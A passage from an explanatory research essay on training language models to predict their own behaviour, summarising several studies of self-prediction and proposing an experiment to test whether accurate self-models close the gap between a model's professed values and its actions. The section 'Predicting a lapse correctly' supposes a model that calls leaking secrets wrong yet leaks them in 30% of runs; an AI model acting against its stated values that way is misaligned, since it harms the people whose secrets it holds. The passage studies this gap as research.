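Karvonen and colleagues tried such a penalty on a model they were training to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. The model's ordinary answers changed only about as much as they would if its numbers were stored less precisely to save memory, but its predictions became no more accurate. Keeping the model's behaviour fixed stops the training data from going out of date, which would be useful to a developer who wanted to add self-prediction to a finished model, but it doesn't give the model any further information about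 itself.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to say how an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint or a description of the user, were removed. All the training answers described the original model, but the models' behaviour drifted somewhat during training, even with a penalty to limit this. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the *new* behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgements of people's conduct, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

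In the invented example, this would be like training a model to report 80, finding that it now says yes 65 times, and then seeing it report a number closer to 65 although nobody had given it the new figure. Guo's team suggests that training led the model to explain its answer using some of the same processing that produces the answer. To test this on the hint questions, the researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that altered the answer tended to alter the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with about 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

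They think this happens when the training descriptions stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. One of their experiments, which varied the size of each training update, did not fit this explanation, so other conditions probably matter too. The method also concerns individual answers, where the model can process the actual prompt while describing what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar's results give reason to doubt that the same training would produce accurate reports of tendencies, but nobody has shown that it couldn't.

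### Predicting a lapse correctly

Even a model that reached a fixed point could keep its value–behaviour gap. Suppose it says that leaking secrets is wrong, predicts that it will leak them in 30 of 100 runs, and then does. Its self-model is accurate, but the model still acts against the value it professes.

Training a model to report how often it does something gives it no reason to close the gap between its professed values and its behaviour, because the correct answer is whatever rate the researchers measured. If the model leaks secrets in 30% of runs, "30" is correct, and the training doesn't reward it for leaking less or for no longer calling leaks wrong. Blandfort and Pawar did find changes in behaviour, but the models may not have changed because they learned something about themselves. Training adjusts the same network that produces the behaviour, so training on false numbers could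 have had the same effect.

Comparing three copies of a model would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy on the true rates of its own behaviour, train another on the same numbers shuffled between categories, and leave the third alone. They would then measure what each copy endorses, what it predicts it will do and what it does in new conversations. If the first two copies changed their behaviour equally, the training itself would probably be responsible. If only the copy trained on the true rates began to qualify its professed values or act on them more often, that would be evidence that its inaccurate self-model had contributed to the gap.
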